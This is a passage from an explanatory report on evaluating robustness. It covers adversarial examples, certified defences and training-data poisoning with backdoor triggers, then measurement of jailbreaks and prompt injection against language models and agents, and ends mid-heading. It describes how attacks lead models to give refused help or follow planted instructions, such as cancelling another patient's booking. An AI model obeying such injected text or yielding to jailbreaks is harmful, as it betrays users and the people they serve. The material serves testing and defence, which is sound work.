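A gradient can also vanish by accident. Multiplying all of a classifier's internal scores by 1,000 does not change which label scores highest, but it pushes the model's confidence so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero. Croce and Hein found a model whose accuracy fell only from 81.3% to 79.7% under an attack that used this loss, but fell to about 40% under other attacks.

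Athalye and colleagues list several checks for whether an attack is working. An attack that takes many steps should do better than one that takes a single step, and access to the gradient should help. Raising ε should cause more images to be misclassified. With no limit on ε, accuracy should fall to zero, because the attacker could replace each photograph with one from another category. If it doesn't, the attack is failing and the test needs repair. But a test can pass these checks and still be unreliable, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Some defences that inject noise hide their gradients without showing the usual warning signs.

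### A standard set of attacks

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that developers would not have to tune an attack themselves. It combines four attacks. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the usual loss and the other using a loss that doesn't change when the classifier's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and needs no gradient. The classifier is counted as failing on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

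The evaluation covered 49 published models that involved no randomness. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Results for three CIFAR-10 models show that testing with one attack is not enough.

| Accuracy after | Adversarial training (2018) | k-winners-take-all (2020) | Another defence (2020) |
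|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.1% | 79.3% | 93.5% |
| PGD variant, usual loss | 44.8% | 40.0% | 89.5% |
| PGD variant, second loss | 44.3% | 32.3% | 0.0% |
| FAB | 44.8% | 79.3% | 0.0% |
| Square Attack | 53.1% | 20.4% | 35.8% |
| All four combined | 44.0% | 18.5% | 0.0% |
| Attacks in the original paper | 47.0% | 52.4% | 31.4% |

The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, so the output changes abruptly as the input changes and the gradient is useless to an attacker. Square Attack, which doesn't use the gradient, was the most effective attack against it, and this is one of the warning signs. Adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to classify the altered inputs correctly, held up against all four attacks.

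Croce and colleagues then used AutoAttack to build RobustBench, a public leaderboard. They exclude models that have zero gradients, give random outputs or run an optimization before each answer, because these features tend to make standard attacks fail without making the model safer. A buyer who wants one of the excluded types needs a custom test. AutoAttack remains a standard choice. For example, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, from November 2026, uses it with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

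Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. The next step is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences, although nearly all the developers had already run adaptive attacks. Some had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence. The successful attacks were simpler than the developers' and used known techniques, but no single strategy worked on all 13 defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

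They advise attacking the whole system where possible. For the insurer, the system includes the quality check that rejects poor photographs. An edit that causes a wrong diagnosis but fails the quality check earns the clinic nothing, so a tester who leaves out the check will overstate the danger.

### Certificates from added noise

Randomized smoothing produces certificates for large networks. It replaces the network with a "smoothed" classifier, which returns the label the network gives most often to copies of a photograph with random noise added. Cohen and colleagues have a method for certifying its answer.

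1. Choose a noise level σ, and train the network on noisy images so that it can still read them.
2. Make 100 noisy copies of the photograph and see which label the network gives most often.
3. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label. From the count, calculate a number p that is below the label's true probability with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is more than one half, return the label with a certified radius. Otherwise, give no answer.

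The radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve. No change with an ℓ2 length below R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90,300 of the 100,000 copies get the label "not severe". Then p is about 0.90, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, and R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. An attack of that size could change 100 brightness values by about 16 steps each, or 1,000 values by about 5 steps each.

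The proof works because editing the photograph only shifts the distribution of noisy copies, and the shifted distribution overlaps heavily with the original. Cohen and colleagues showed that, even for the worst-case network, the label's probability after a change of length ‖δ‖ is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, the probability stays at 75% or more after a change of length 0.3. At length 0.64, the guaranteed minimum falls to 50%, and another label could become as likely. The proof requires no assumptions about the network's design, so it applies to networks of any size.

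With more noise, a classifier can be certified against larger changes, but images become harder to recognize. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correct within a radius of 0.5, using a classifier with 67% clean accuracy. Within a radius of 2.0, they certified at most 19%, with 57% clean accuracy. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. Later researchers have used image-generating models to remove the noise before classification, an approach that *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes as state of the art.

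The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a hospital that runs the original network gets no protection. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong diagnosis can also have a large radius. It doesn't cover changes larger than the radius, and even a slight rotation or crop can be very large in ℓ2 distance because it changes nearly every pixel. A radius of 0.64 is also too small to cover the usual CIFAR-10 attack, which can have an ℓ2 size of up to 1.74. An attacker who stays just inside the radius can still make the vote so close that the classifier often declines to answer.

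Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that this makes the method unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute. It proposes networks with a built-in limit on how fast their scores can change as the input changes. If an input change of length 1 can narrow the gap between the top two scores by at most 2, a gap of 1 gives a guaranteed radius of 0.5 without sampling.

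Tested and certified figures are comparable only if they have the same denominator. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), tested robustness exceeds certified accuracy by up to about 30 points. Part of this gap arises because the tested figure covers only cases that the model initially got right, while the certified figure counts mistakes and missing answers as failures.

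### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not the accuracy the same network would reach after normal training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with normally trained counterparts. Where nobody had published a figure for the exact architecture, Bunzel used one for a related architecture.

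| Images and permitted change | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost | Lost, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points (10 models) |
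| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points (30 models) |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories. Bunzel could match 184 models, 94 of them only approximately. Leaving out the approximate matches hardly changes the CIFAR-10 results but lowers the CIFAR-100 figure by 3.5 points. Bunzel also took the normal accuracies from published sources instead of retraining the networks. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models in the first row used extra training data, which may hide some of the loss in accuracy.

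The most robust CIFAR-10 model against perturbations of up to 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.3%. The best normally trained model of any architecture reaches 99.5% clean accuracy. Nobody has published the accuracy of the robust model's exact architecture after normal training, so we don't know how much clean accuracy it lost through robust training. The robustness record seems to have stood since 2024, the date of the newest model on RobustBench. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed a network with the same architecture first.

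Scores had risen substantially before that, from 44% for the 2018 model in the AutoAttack table to about 67% in 2021 and 75% in 2024. The highest achievable score may be below 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites research that projected a plateau near 90%, partly because some altered images fool people too.

Whether the protection is worth its price depends on how often attacks happen. Take the averages for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and suppose that a normally trained model would be 95.1% accurate on ordinary images and always wrong under attack. If a share q of inputs are attacks, the two models have equal overall accuracy when

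95.1 × (1 − q) = 87.5 × (1 − q) + 53.4 × q

which gives a q of about 12%. Below that, adversarial training causes more errors than it prevents. It can still pay if a successful attack costs much more than an ordinary mistake, as it might for the insurer.

### Real attackers and tiny changes

Gilmer and colleagues object that most of this research does not match any real security problem. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognizes the video. The viewers don't mind visible changes, so pirates crop the picture or film a television screen. A limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel would rule out these methods.

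The clinic owner may not need to edit anything either. Uploading a photograph of another patient's diseased eye would get the same payment, and the model's answer would be correct for that photograph. Gilmer and colleagues treat an easier route like this as a sign that testing with adversarial examples may not address the real security problem. The insurer should check that each photograph belongs to the right patient before spending much on defenses against pixel attacks.

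Real attackers may not use gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites an earlier finding of no concrete evidence that anyone had used them to evade a network intrusion detector. Attackers can't normally see such a detector's parameters, and the features of network traffic constrain one another in ways that pixels don't. But attackers can still do harm without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the best, much as Square Attack does.

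Defenders of the small-change test reply that it is a necessary first step, and Croce and colleagues call this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also defends the test on scientific grounds, because it reveals a large gap between machines and people even on tasks where machines are more accurate. *Position* (2025) describes small changes as a "toy" problem on which progress has still been slow, often because of poor evaluations. Because the problem has exact rules, researchers can at least establish that a defence has failed.

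A model that fails against pixel changes of up to 8/255 will also fail against any attacker who can make those changes and others, because giving an attacker more options cannot raise robust accuracy. A high score at 8/255 doesn't show that the model will withstand larger changes. Even a low score may not matter if the attacker can't make arbitrary pixel edits, for example because they have to hold a printed picture in front of a camera.

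Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image models on visible changes, including coloured geometric patterns laid over the picture. Six people who viewed patterned images stayed above 93% accuracy at every pattern strength, while most of the models tested alongside them often did much worse. Across all the changes, the best model had an attack success rate of 10.3%. The rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size and about 3 for each tenfold increase in training data, though the larger models also tended to have more data. Many of these changes were fixed patterns or ordinary image damage that nobody had optimized against each model, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

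### Tampering with the training data

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or relabels training cases to damage a model before anyone uses it. Some poisoning lowers overall accuracy. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, in effect a shortcut that the model follows only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a small mark in one corner. Backdoors are harder to notice because the model behaves normally on other inputs.

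To measure the effect of poisoning, a tester limits how much of the training data the attacker controls, trains one model on clean data and one on poisoned data, and compares them. Suppose the tester adds 50 marked photographs of healthy eyes, labelled "severe", to 10,000 training photographs (all figures here are invented). On unmarked photographs, the clean model is 92.0% accurate and the poisoned model 91.8%. The tester then adds the mark to 1,000 new photographs of healthy eyes. The clean model labels 4% of them "severe" and the poisoned model 91%, so the poisoning accounts for 87 percentage points. Without the clean model, the tester would have attributed the full 91% to the backdoor. Results vary with the random seed used in training, so the tester should repeat the comparison with several seeds.

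As with altered images, a failed poisoning attempt does not prove that a model is safe, but some training methods allow a certificate. A developer can divide the training data into 50 separate parts, train a model on each, and let the models vote. If each new case goes into only one part, chosen without regard to the other cases, it can change at most one vote. When the vote on a photograph is 40 to 10, an attacker would have to add at least 15 cases to produce a tie. However, each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data.

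## Measuring resistance to attack in language models and agents

The hospital's booking agent faces two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that a model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something the model will read, such as a referral letter or a web page, so that the model follows them instead of its assigned task.

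In tests on photographs, limiting the change to each pixel value to, for example, 8/255 keeps the altered picture close to the original. No similar limit works for text, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while two requests for the same thing may share no words. The attacker also doesn't need to start from a harmless original. Testers therefore can't measure accuracy under every change up to some size, and must instead specify the attacker's situation, including what the attacker can see and how many attempts they get. Someone must also judge whether each response means the attack succeeded, because an open-ended reply has no single correct label.

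### What an attack success rate estimates

The usual measure is the attack success rate. In most studies of language models, it is the share of the attacker's goals that the tester counts as achieved, so it is a rate per goal and not per attempt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat it as an estimate of an underlying probability:

true success rate = Pr(the attacker achieves a randomly drawn goal)

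Three choices determine this probability: the criterion for success, the distribution from which the goals are drawn, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Two rates can be compared only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and the tests measure them validly. Chouldechova and colleagues give the analogy of comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate. A higher rate for the new drug would not show that it was better, however many patients took part.

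A high attack success rate is weak evidence that a model is unsafe if the attacker's goals are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study, which had reported that models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any jailbreak. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering these would not violate the developers' usage policies under any reasonable reading. Of the ten prompts about political activities, the researchers judged that only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless.

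### One attempt or many

The attacker's conditions include the number of attempts, which studies often fail to match across methods. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a 2023 study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The new method got 392 responses for each goal and counted as successful if the best one passed, while the older method got one response. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts 98% of the time, so the two figures can't show which method is better.

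Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is then

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

The average chance per attempt isn't enough to predict this figure, though. If half of the goals have a 4% chance per attempt and the other half have none, the average is still 2%, but the expected success rate after 50 attempts is

½ × (1 − 0.96⁵⁰) = 43.5%

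and no number of attempts can take it above 50%.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same effect in an experiment with 100 prompts and two Llama 2 models. They collected 49 responses to each prompt at each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it slightly for others that had started near zero, and even a small increase from near zero makes at least one success in 49 attempts much more likely.

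They also sent the 160 prompts unchanged to a Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. The earlier study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak on that model and less than 60% for most of the others. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, and the 83% also includes prompts that a model ought to answer. Still, anyone who reports a new attack's best result from many attempts should show that it beats sending the unchanged prompt the same number of times.

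The attack budget can affect which of two attacks looks stronger. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) first measured success rates of 64% and 32% for two attacks on the model Vicuna. When they limited both to five responses per goal, the first scored 16% and the second 66%. They also reduced the number of separate searches in the first attack, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

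Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found another reversal, in which an attack that was weaker on the first attempt had overtaken its rival by the fifteenth. They developed a way to predict success after many attempts from a smaller test. The tester makes n attempts at each goal and uses the counts of successes to estimate how the chance of success varies between goals. A single number a then describes how slowly or quickly the remaining goals fall:

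success after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − success after n attempts) × (n/N)ᵃ

If attacks achieve 60% of goals within 100 attempts and a is 0.3 (invented figures), the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1⁰·³, or about 80%. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, such forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which assumed that each goal's true chance of success equalled its observed rate, was off by 12.04 points. It assigns no chance of success to a goal with no successes in 100 attempts, although attacks achieve many such goals later.

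Feng and colleagues' formula has the opposite weakness. It assumes that every goal has some chance of success, however small, so the forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase. In the example where half of the goals can never succeed, the forecast would eventually be too high. Their tests support forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000, but a forecast for a million would rest mostly on the assumption that every goal can succeed.

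*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal as achieved only if every attempt succeeds, which measures how dependable an attack is. A defender usually needs to know whether any attempt succeeds, because one success may be enough for the attacker.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Reading thousands of responses takes a long time, so testers usually have a program or another language model judge them. Suppose 2% of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the judge catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures. It flags 18 of the 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures, so the measured success rate is 6.7%, and only about a quarter of the flagged responses are real successes.

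If t is the share of successes that the judge catches and f is the share of failures that it wrongly flags, then on average

measured rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

A tester who knows t and f can work backwards:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (t − f) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

When successes are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in f. A tester who took f to be 6% would estimate a success rate of 0.8% instead of 2%. Estimating f to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 human-labelled failures.

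A judge's errors can distort a comparison between two models even when the same judge scores both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on each model, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On the first model, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. On the second, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, which gives 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its responses. They also cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for a Claude Haiku model and 40% for a Claude Sonnet model, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

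The way responses are judged can affect an attack's measured success rate more than the choice of attack does. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small models, using 50 requests. One check counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. By that standard, one attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) and ranked first. When a language model judged whether the responses were specific and convincing answers, the same attack succeeded in four cases (2.7%) and ranked last. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed merely restated the request.

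More attempts give the judge more chances to err. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, independently each time, and one flagged response out of 50 counts as a failure. A model that never says anything harmful will then "fail" on 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92% of goals. Nguyen and colleagues tested a Llama 2 model on 50 requests without any jailbreak. With one response per request, all three automatic judges gave a success rate of 0%. With 100 responses per request, the refusal-phrase check counted 100% of the requests as successful, a trained classifier counted 80% and the language-model judge counted 50%. One of the researchers read the responses and put the figure at about 42%, though without a formal standard. Repetition therefore exposed a real weakness, but its measured size depended on the judge.

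*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels. On responses from one Llama model, one judge had an AUC of between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, so at times it did no better than guessing. The study also corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people agreed were harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest after this correction. That attack generates very many responses and picks the one most likely to count as harmful, so it also picks responses that the judge wrongly flags.

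The title somewhat overstates the finding. People labelled only responses that a separate automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that are easy for judges to classify. The result therefore applies to the doubtful cases, though those cases determine the success rate. Polling several judges does not solve the problem, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

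The success of a prompt injection is often easier to judge. If an attacker wants the booking agent to cancel another patient's appointment, the tester can check in the database whether the appointment was cancelled.

### Attackers who adapt

Many developers test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against attacks adapted to them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally shown attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks had previously defeated defences for image classifiers in the same way.

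A fixed list of attacks is still useful for checking that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness. But to support a claim of resistance, the tester should tell the attackers how the defence works, let them revise their attempts after seeing the responses, and set their budget beforehand. Some attackers should be people, because automated attacks can miss what a skilled person finds. The developer also has to keep the final attackers out of training to avoid a form of leakage, in which a good score may show only that the model has learned to resist those particular attackers.

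OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on how the company tested the model's safety, describes both kinds of test. For the fixed test, OpenAI used prompts that attacker models had written to get past earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. For the adaptive test, attackers talked with the model and changed their approach based on its replies. The model passed a test of n attempts only if it never gave unsafe help. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessors on both tests.

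The fixed test exaggerates such an improvement because its prompts were selected for defeating older models. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each independently fails on a random 10% of possible prompts. If the tester keeps only the prompts the old model failed, the old model will score 0% and the new one about 90%. OpenAI acknowledges that older models are expected to score lower for this reason. In a separate announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI chose those prompts in the same way, the selection accounts for part of the gap. The adaptive test is better evidence, because the attackers could look for Astra's own weaknesses.

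### Effort and harm

A success rate at one budget does not measure the effort an attack requires, so the tester can also record the number of attempts, the time or the money needed to reach the first success. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the first success takes 50 attempts on average, but about half of all attackers succeed by the 35th.

In a real test, the attacker will fail to achieve some goals before the budget runs out. Leaving these goals out makes the model look weaker than it is, and recording the budget as the effort they required also understates that effort. The median effort across all goals avoids both errors as long as the attacker achieves at least half of them. Feng and colleagues estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to achieve 95% of the goals. From tests of 200 attempts, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 for three combinations of attack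 and model, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

The value of what the attacker obtained is a separate question. The scoring instructions that Nguyen and colleagues used for their language-model judge give a refusal zero. Any other response gets a score from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and another for how convincing it is, which combine into

score = (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

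A response with scores of 4 and 3 gets 0.625, and anything above 0.5 counts as a success. But specific and convincing instructions may still be wrong. The human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* deliberately ignored correctness and rated whether the model complied, so they could count code as harmful even if it would not run. This standard is sensible for studying refusals but poor for estimating how much damage a jailbreak could do.

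After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, SecurityWeek reported. If so, the model may have answered requests it was meant to refuse without making anyone more dangerous. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but an outside expert could check it by comparing the outputs with what a person can find without the model. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting compliance, severity and the resources the attacker used separately, because readers could not tell from a single number which of them had changed.

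### The cost of refusing too much

A model that refuses every request has a perfect attack success rate of zero. The tester therefore also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a patient's question about how many eye drops would be dangerous. In this invented example, the tester gives each model 100 attacks and 100 harmless requests.

| | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
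|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 100 |
| Model B | 3 | 4 |
| Model C | 1 | 25 |

Model A is useless. To choose between B and C, the hospital needs to know how common attacks are. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are attacks, and the harmless requests resemble those in the test. Compared with B, model C would then prevent two more successful attacks and refuse about 21,000 more harmless requests. That could be worthwhile if an attack exposed every patient's records, but not if it only made the model write something rude. Most real requests are less sensitive than those in the test, so the true number of refusals would probably be lower.

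Newer models don't always improve on both measures. In cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both. Tests of prompt injection in agents need a similar check. If a booking agent stops work whenever a letter contains an instruction, attackers can't hijack it that way, but it will also ignore a doctor who writes "please book within two weeks". The tester should count how many ordinary bookings the agent completes, with and without an attack.

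### What developers report

Test conditions can affect a published attack success rate more than which model was tested. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 against adaptive prompt injection in several settings, and VentureBeat reported the results from the model's February 2026 system card. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. The success rate was much higher when the agent worked through a graphical interface with extended reasoning turned on.

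| Attempts | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | not reported by VentureBeat |
| 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 98% of attacks would have succeeded within 20 attempts. The actual rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others, or later attempts must have repeated earlier failures. A hospital can't calculate the 200-attempt rate from the single-attempt rate, or the reverse, so it needs the developer to report both.

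OpenAI's main figures for prompt injection are averages per attempt. The company distinguishes direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, from indirect attacks, which arrive in material that the agent reads. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, so 0.21% succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker making 100 attempts would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure would be lower if the failures came from a few weak scenarios, but the average doesn't reveal whether they did.

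An attack success rate of zero should also be reported with its sample size. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, the result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

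The system that developers test sometimes differs from the product people use. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers and other safeguards that it adds in production. This isolates the model's own resistance, and the complete product should be harder to break. Conversely, a customer who builds on the bare model may get less protection than tests of the complete product suggest. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where Anthropic adds safety instructions, than through the programming interface without them.

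Comparing scores across system cards is risky because the tests change. OpenAI dropped two of its prompt-injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed jailbreak prompts that all its models had consistently handled safely, and it attributed some of the remaining failures to mistakes by the grader. Removing easy prompts lowers a score even when the model hasn't changed. If a model handles 290 of 300 prompts safely and the developer drops 200 that every model passes, its score falls from 97% to 90%.

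A hospital's agent might have its own instructions, be able to change a database, and read letters that its developers have never seen. To find out whether the agent resists prompt injection, the hospital has to test the complete system on a copy of the database, with attackers who know how the system works. If the hospital expects the agent to handle 500 letters a day, an attacker could try many times, so a test that allows only one attempt per goal would provide very little information about the agent's resistance.

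## Whether one kind of robustness brings another

A full set of tests is expensive, so the screening programme and the insurer would save money if a cheap test, such as blurring stored photographs, predicted the results of the others.

Suppose that accuracy at new clinics varies between models with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that it has a correlation r with accuracy on blurred photographs (an invented case, with bell-shaped errors). A prediction based on the blurred photographs then has an error with a standard deviation of

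5 × √(1 − r²)

With r = 0.76, this is 3.3 points, so one prediction in 20 would miss by more than 6.4 points. That is too imprecise to check a tolerance of 5 points. Getting 95% of predictions within 2 points would take a correlation of about 0.98.

### Artificial damage and natural change

Taori and colleagues studied ImageNet models with special robustness training or extra data. They measured effective robustness, meaning accuracy beyond what a model's ordinary score predicts, on damaged images and on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. The correlation between the two was 0.24, so one explained only about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation between resistance to attacks and effective robustness on the rebuilt test set was −0.05.

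Scores on brightened or blurred images correlated more strongly with scores on newly collected photographs than the average score across all kinds of damage did. But models trained on brightened or blurred images did not gain substantial effective robustness on those photographs, so improving a model's score on the damaged images does not necessarily improve its score on the new photographs.

Robustness did carry over to ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One model trained to resist attacks was 22.7 points above the line on ImageNet-R and 5.7 points more accurate than the same network without that training.

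Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about using artificial damage as a proxy for real conditions in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They studied models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car and so on. They compared each model's score under 15 kinds of artificial damage with its score on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

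| Artificial damage | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 kinds | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

They conclude that researchers do not need to collect photographs in bad weather, but the results in the table give reason for more caution. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a tester can't choose the right kind of artificial damage by matching its name to the real weather.

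These results conflict less with those of Taori and colleagues than they seem. Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores, and a better model tends to score higher on both tests. Taori and colleagues removed that effect. A buyer cares about raw scores, but the ordinary test may already predict them, as it did for the rebuilt ImageNet. For models with different training data, *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* recommends combining several ordinary tests, because the combination usually predicts accuracy under new conditions better than a single test does.

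With larger models, even performance on one set of artificial distortions can be a poor predictor of performance on another. Li and colleagues found that scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off, while the same models still differed widely on the unfamiliar distortions in LAION-C. This is partly because the researchers tuned the LAION-C distortions to range from easy to nearly impossible.

### Adversarial training can strengthen a shortcut

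Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) showed in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that training a model to resist attacks can make it rely more on shortcuts, even though attackers could exploit those shortcuts.

Suppose a model adds up two features, each +1 for severe disease and −1 otherwise. One describes the retina and the other describes a printed caption that nearly always agrees with the diagnosis. The model can give the retina a weight of 1 and ignore the caption, or give each a weight of 0.5. When the features agree, the total is the same. Now let an attacker change the features by a combined ℓ2 length of 0.8. The attacker can shift the total by

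- 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 if the model uses only the retina
- 0.8 × √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.57 if it uses both

An attacker has to split the budget between the two features if the model uses both, so training against ℓ2 attacks encourages the model to use the caption. If a severely ill patient's photograph then lacks a caption, the two features sum to zero, while the model that used only the retina would still be right.

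An ℓ∞ limit applies to each feature separately, so the attacker can change both features by 0.8 and shift the total by 0.8 in either case. The caption helps against this attack only if its feature has a larger scale. If that feature were +3 or −3, a weight of 0.17 would be enough, and the attacker could shift the total by only about 0.53.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained image models. In one test, they used pictures of objects pasted onto new backgrounds. When the background came from a random category instead of the object's own, a normally trained ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and the version with the strongest ℓ2 training lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten ℓ2 models lost more accuracy than their normally trained counterparts, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ models did.

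Tests with damaged images would not have revealed this problem. On ImageNet-C, the models' accuracy fell roughly in proportion to their ordinary accuracy, because blur and noise affect the object and the background alike and don't change which backgrounds objects appear against. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings, adversarially trained models lost more accuracy than their ordinary accuracy would predict.

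A shortcut can raise robust accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 photographs so that the colour helped predict the label. Models trained with a stronger link between tint and label were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images had the same link.

Adversarial training may have a smaller effect on background reliance in other models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of background test on 11 adversarially trained models and 11 normally trained counterparts. Wrong backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points in the adversarially trained models and about 6 in the normally trained ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

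### When a small change alters the right answer

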